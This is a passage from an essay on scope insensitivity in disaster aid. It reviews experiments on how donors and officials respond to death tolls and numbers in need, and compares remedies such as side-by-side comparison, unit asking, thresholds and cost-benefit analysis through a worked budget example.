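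The rate depends on a few enormous disasters. In *The donation response to natural disasters*, Smith, Ottoni-Wilhelm and Scharf reanalysed the same data on 381 disasters, 124 of which received private donations. When they left out the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, the estimated rate per death fell by more than half. They argue for using logarithms, which keep a few extreme cases from dominating the result and turn the estimates into elasticities. The elasticity of donations was 0.47 for deaths and 0.12 for people affected, though the second was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The numbers of deaths and people affected mattered about equally for whether a disaster received any donations.

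Donors therefore do respond to scope, but mainly to the number of dead, whom they can no longer help. They may be using the death toll to judge how badly off the survivors are, but it is a poor guide. Across all natural disasters from 1968 to 2015, the number of deaths and the number of people affected were almost uncorrelated, and none of the twenty worst disasters by one measure were among the twenty worst by the other. Smith and colleagues suggest another explanation for the weak response to the number affected, which is that officials often estimate it badly. These errors would hide some of its real relationship with donations.

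News coverage also affects aid. The economist David Strömberg studied whether the US government sent aid after a disaster, and used competing news stories to separate the effect of coverage from that of the disaster itself. Once he had separated them, the number of deaths no longer had a significant effect, so high death tolls apparently attract aid partly because they attract reporters. Dickert and colleagues add that sudden misfortune arouses more sympathy than lasting hardship, which would have favoured Haiti's earthquake over Pakistan's weeks of flooding.

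Changing one word in an appeal may help. Evangelidis and Van den Bergh also described fictional disasters to more than 900 people, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Participants generally gave more when the death toll was high, even if few survivors needed help. When the description gave the number of people "homeless" instead of the number "affected", participants thought the money should be allocated according to that number. Readers know what a homeless person lacks, so the figure is easier to evaluate.

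### Comparing crises side by side

In another of these experiments, people compared two earthquakes before dividing money between them. One had killed 4,500 people and affected 7,500, and the other had killed 7,500 and affected 4,500. The comparison reversed the usual bias, and more money went to the earthquake with more survivors in need. People also applied the lesson to a third disaster they judged afterwards. But swapping the same two numbers made the point unusually obvious, and real choices rarely look like this, because deaths outnumber people affected in only about 3 per cent of disasters.

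Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested comparisons on people who do this kind of work, 191 officials from 22 US federal agencies. Each official saw six invented programmes and chose the highest cost at which they would fund each one, from a list that ran from under $1,000 to $1 billion. The programmes varied in how many people they reached, how long the effects lasted, and whether they achieved a final goal, such as better health, or only a step towards it, such as clicks on an advertisement. Toma and Bell combined these features into a single measure of impact, on which the best version of a programme scored a thousand times as high as the worst.

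The overall elasticity of the officials' valuations with respect to impact was 0.33. For the number of people reached it was 0.24, almost the same as in the British road survey. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact* says the overall result means that valuations rise 33 per cent when impact doubles, but the correct figure is 26 per cent, because 2^0.33 is 1.26. Over the full range, a thousandfold increase in impact raised the valuation only about tenfold.

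When officials saw two versions of a programme on the same page, the elasticity rose by 0.26, to 0.59. A thousandfold increase in impact would then raise the valuation about sixtyfold, which is a large improvement but still far from proportional. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* notes that the gain came from officials lowering their valuations of the weaker programmes. This helps an agency with a fixed budget, which must cut some programmes to spend more on others.

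The two versions differed in only one feature, which is a strong hint that this feature ought to matter. Disasters differ in dozens of ways, so comparing them would probably help less. The effect also disappeared when officials went back to judging programmes one at a time, whereas it lasted in the earthquake experiment. An agency that wants the benefit should therefore make a comparison every time.

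Comparing the two crises in 2010 would have taken some preparation, because donors had promised much of the money for Haiti before the floods in Pakistan began. An agency could keep a table of the number of people in need and the aid per person in past crises, and add each new crisis to it. Officials who saw $110 per person for Pakistan beside $1,000 for Haiti would at least have had to ask why the amounts were so different.

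### Asking about one person first

In 2013, Christopher Hsee and three colleagues proposed a different remedy, called unit asking, in which people say how much they would give to one member of a group before deciding how much to give to the whole group. The method relies on people's wish to be consistent. In the original experiments, people who were first asked about one person gave more to the group than people who were asked only about the group. Karlsson and colleagues found the same effect in 2020 and extended it to animals. But in 2023 Maier, Caviola and two others found no consistent improvement in sensitivity to scope.

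Moche, Erlandsson and colleagues (2023), in *The potential and pitfalls of unit asking in reducing scope insensitivity*, tested the method on 3,442 Americans who imagined working for an aid organisation. They read about projects that would use drones to fly medicine to people with a parasitic disease in remote parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how strongly they wanted to support the project for the group.

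| Group in need | No smaller request first | First rated a separate, smaller project | First rated one member of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 people (study 1) | 71.9 | 67.1 | – |
| 20 children (study 2) | 81.9 | 76.2 | – |
| 20 adults (study 2) | 77.6 | 70.8 | – |
| 20 children (study 3) | 82.1 | 79.8 | 87.3 |

Asking first about a separate project in another village lowered support for the group, though in the third study the drop could have been due to chance. The second study found no effect for a mixed group of adults and children. Support rose only when people were first asked about one of the same twenty children. Moche and colleagues conclude that both questions should be about the same project. They suggest that people who had already approved one project felt that they had done their part or had less money left.

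The first ratings suggest a simpler explanation. People may have used their first answer as a starting point for the second, so a low first answer would pull the second down. In the third study, the first ratings averaged 64 for a separate project for one child, but 80 for helping one of the twenty. The first study also fits this explanation, because people who began with one adult gave the lowest first ratings and then the lowest ratings to the group.

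Johnson and Finkel (2023), in *Stated-preference tradeoffs between regulatory costs and benefits*, tested unit asking on national spending. According to Moche and colleagues, Johnson and Finkel asked some people how much the nation should spend to prolong one American's life before asking about 100 lives, and found a clear effect. The one life was not described as part of the hundred, which counts against the idea that unit asking works only when both questions concern the same project. Moche and colleagues reply that people may have seen all Americans as one group.

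These results don't show that unit asking makes people much more sensitive to scope. A method that doubled every donation would raise gifts to a group of 20 children without making anyone value 200 children more than 20. To show greater sensitivity, researchers would have to run a scope test both with and without unit asking. Moche and colleagues also asked for the highest acceptable cost in dollars, and unit asking did not help on that measure in any of the three studies. An aid agency could do better if it chose a reasonable amount per person and multiplied that by the number of people.

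### What the next dollar would do

The amount of aid per person doesn't show what the money achieves. Dickert and colleagues, following Jonathan Baron and Ewa Szymanska, recommend that organisations look at a project's average benefit per dollar and its marginal benefit, which is the good that one more dollar would do. A charity that has already vaccinated every child it can reach may have a high average benefit, but another million dollars might achieve little.

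Because aid has fixed costs, the first million dollars spent on a crisis may help hardly anyone while the second helps thousands. Before the first truckload of food can be delivered, there must be a road and a warehouse. An agency that divides its money equally among ten crises could pay for ten warehouses and have little left for food.

Toma and Bell tested a simple calculator that showed officials the yearly cost per person who would benefit, next to each possible cost of a programme. This is similar to rescaling a national budget into dollars per person. The calculator raised the elasticity by 0.20, to 0.53. In a separate sample of 500 Americans, the calculator and the side-by-side display together raised it from 0.21 to about 0.60. But the calculator gives an average cost, so it would not have shown that the best uses of the money already had funding.

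### Thresholds that trigger action

Better comparisons help only if someone makes them, so Slovic and several colleagues have suggested thresholds that would require an organisation to act once a crisis endangers a certain number of lives. Officials would then have to act even if the crisis had not made the news. The case for thresholds rests mainly on this reasoning, and neither Slovic nor Dickert and colleagues report a trial of one.

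Slovic accepts that the Genocide Convention has not worked. The United Nations adopted it in 1948, and member states promised to prevent and punish genocide. Slovic recounts that the United States took forty years to ratify a weakened version, partly because critics objected that the treaty did not make clear how many deaths would require action. The Reagan administration then sided with Saddam Hussein's government as that government was destroying Iraq's rural Kurdish population.

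A precise death threshold would leave governments with one less excuse for inaction, but they could still dispute the count. In 2005, estimates of the deaths in Darfur ranged from 60,000 to 400,000. Under a threshold of 100,000, governments could have cited an estimate to justify either intervening or staying out. A threshold based on deaths also triggers aid only after many people have died. One based on the number of people without clean water would release money while it could still save them.

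### Writing down the reasons

Dickert and colleagues would also require officials to give reasons for inaction. A 1946 law already requires US agencies to explain the rules they make, and courts can strike down a rule that has no reasonable basis. But officials usually do not have to explain why they ignored a flood.

In *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, Chen and Libgober (2022) tested whether explaining a choice makes people more sensitive to scope. They asked 1,171 Americans whether the government should spend $30 million to extend crop insurance to new areas. Some read that this would create 500 jobs ($60,000 per job) and others that it would create 2,500 ($12,000 per job). Support was 2 percentage points lower for the larger number of jobs among people who did not have to explain their choice first, but 8 points higher among those who first wrote a few sentences of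 explanation. The 10-point difference between the two groups was on the borderline of statistical significance.

Some participants also did a short cost-benefit calculation before choosing. They said what one job was worth to them, multiplied that by the number of jobs and subtracted the cost. This is close to unit asking with the multiplication written out. It widened the gap by only 5 points, which could easily be chance. Support was about 11 points higher for 2,500 jobs than for 500 among participants who did both procedures, and 5 points lower among those who did neither. People asked to do both were more likely to quit the survey, but the result changed little when Chen and Libgober included those who had chosen before quitting.

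Having people write down their reasons can also make their decisions worse. A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people who must justify themselves sometimes choose whichever option is easiest to defend. After an earthquake, they might use the death toll to defend their choice. It would be safer to have them fill in "the number of people who need help and the cost of helping them" on a form than to let them write whatever reasons they like.

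### Dividing $100 million between an earthquake and a flood

Suppose an agency has $100 million for two disasters. An earthquake has killed 50,000 people and left 200,000 in need, while a flood has killed 500 and left 2 million in need. Two departments look at the disasters separately, and the agency gives $60 million to the earthquake and $40 million to the flood. That is $300 per person in need after the earthquake and $20 after the flood.

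The agency then puts the two disasters side by side. If its officials respond to the number in need with an elasticity of 0.59, the flood, with ten times as many people, gets 3.9 times as much money. The split becomes roughly $20 million for the earthquake and $80 million for the flood. (Toma and Bell measured what officials would pay for separate programmes, so applying their figure to a shared budget is only an illustration.)

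Next, the officials ask what one person needs. They settle on $300 for an earthquake survivor and $80 for a flood survivor. Multiplying by the number of people in need gives $60 million for Haiti and $160 million for Pakistan, which together are more than twice the budget. If each disaster gets the same share of what it needs, Haiti receives $27 million and Pakistan receives $73 million.

To find out what the next dollar would do, they break the work into parts:

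| Work | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood: clean water | $40 million | 10,000 | $4,000 |
| Earthquake: surgery and clean water | $10 million | 2,000 | $5,000 |
| Flood: food for young children | $50 million | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Earthquake: shelter | $50 million | 1,000 | $50,000 |
| Flood: rebuilding clinics | $70 million | 1,000 | $70,000 |

The first three items use up the budget exactly. If the agency can also fund part of an item and save a proportional number of lives, and if it always starts with the cheapest work in each disaster, the four splits compare as follows:

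| Method | Earthquake | Flood | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate judgements | $60 million | $40 million | 13,000 |
| Side by side | $20 million | $80 million | 16,200 |
| Sum per person | $27 million | $73 million | 15,600 |
| Lowest cost per life first | $10 million | $90 million | 17,000 |

The side-by-side comparison achieves most of the improvement. The sum per person does slightly worse because it spreads money across every need, including those that are expensive to meet. With other numbers the order could change, but if the estimates are right, first funding the aid that saves lives at the lowest cost will always save at least as many lives as the alternatives.

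A threshold would mainly change when the aid arrives. Suppose the agency releases $5 million within two days if a disaster leaves 100,000 people in need, and $20 million if it leaves a million in need. The earthquake would get $5 million and the flood $20 million before anyone had finished the table. Neither sum exceeds that disaster's share of the final split, and the clean water would arrive sooner.

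Finally, the officials must write down why they are leaving the other work undone. They can defend postponing the clinics but hesitate over the shelter. Moving $10 million from food to shelter would house 40,000 people and save 200 of them, but 1,000 children would die as a result. The officials might reasonably want to fund some shelter, since a count of lives saved doesn't measure months of cold and fear. But they would have to explain why housing 40,000 people justifies a net loss of 800 lives.

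### Whether calculation should overrule feeling

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, argued in 2000 that cost-benefit analysis protects officials from biased judgement. People worry too much about dangers that come easily to mind, and have trouble grasping how large costs and benefits are. An agency that has to add up all the costs and benefits cannot base its decision on one vivid disaster.

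Chen and Libgober checked 422 publications that cited Sunstein's article and found none that had tested this claim. Their own results give it mixed support. The calculation clearly reduced party loyalty. People were about 30 points more likely to support a highway bill when it came from their own party, but only 19 points more likely after working out its costs and benefits. The improvement in sensitivity to scope was small and uncertain. Sunstein's best reply is that the participants were free to ignore their own sums. If an agency has to follow a formula that gives every life the same value, its decision will reflect the number of lives regardless of how its officials feel.

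In *Priceless* (2004), the economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling argue that no such formula can work, because life and health have no meaningful price. A worker who accepts a slightly more dangerous job for higher pay has not agreed that a factory may poison her neighbours at the same rate. They also argue that analysts tend to leave out whatever they cannot price, which in effect values it at zero. The table, for example, left out the misery of the homeless earthquake survivors. Prices may also be wrong, and Finkel and Johnson warn that agencies that undervalue reductions in risk will reject regulations worth their cost.

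Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that officials who refuse to name a price still set one implicitly. An official who funds shelter instead of food has accepted some rate of exchange between them, and the public can criticise that rate only if it is visible. This is a strong argument for showing the consequences of a choice, but a weaker one for converting them all into dollars. The agency in the example compared lives with lives, so it did not need the value of a statistical life. It would need that value, or something like it, to decide whether its budget should be $200 million instead of $100 million. Ackerman and Heinzerling's objection is therefore stronger against the pricing of safety regulations than against ranking aid projects by cost per life saved.

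Slovic shares Sunstein's distrust of feeling more than their distrust of markets in lives. He wants laws and institutions to take over when feeling fails, though he does not want officials to stop feeling, and he hopes reporters will make distant atrocities vivid. The obvious objection is that governments write the laws and can decline to apply them, as they have with the Genocide Convention. Slovic's best answer is that public feeling had not stopped these massacres either. With a law, campaigners can at least hold a government to its promise.

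All these remedies face a democratic objection. Aid is the public's money, and if voters care more about an earthquake than a flood, officials who correct for that may be replacing the public's values with their own. Officials also have little claim to better judgement, since their elasticity in Toma and Bell's experiment was 0.33, not much higher than the public's 0.21.

One reply is that many people want the correction. An official who gives aid in proportion to need follows a principle that most participants in the Vienna food-aid study endorsed, though many of them then broke it. People's answers also depend on the format of the question, so there may be no single public value to overrule. For example, someone who gives more to the earthquake when she hears about it alone, but more to the flood when she sees both, has expressed two opinions, the second based on more information.

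This reply fails if people still prefer to give aid to the earthquake victims after seeing the figures. They may feel a special duty to a neighbouring country, or think that a state without a working capital should come first. These are values, not errors of scale, and an official who calls them biases is making a moral claim that no experiment supports. The official also chooses which figures people see, and a table of lives saved favours the flood, while one of people housed might favour the earthquake. An agency can reduce this problem by publishing several measures and letting outsiders question its choice.

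Private donors can send their money wherever they like, and a charity that has raised money for Haiti can't simply spend it in Pakistan. But a government can offset the imbalance with its own funds. If private donors have already paid for the surgery, water and shelter after the earthquake, its aid agency can spend all $100 million on the flood. This would correct the overall imbalance without overriding any donor, although the agency would still have to justify the decision to taxpayers who would have preferred to help the earthquake's survivors.
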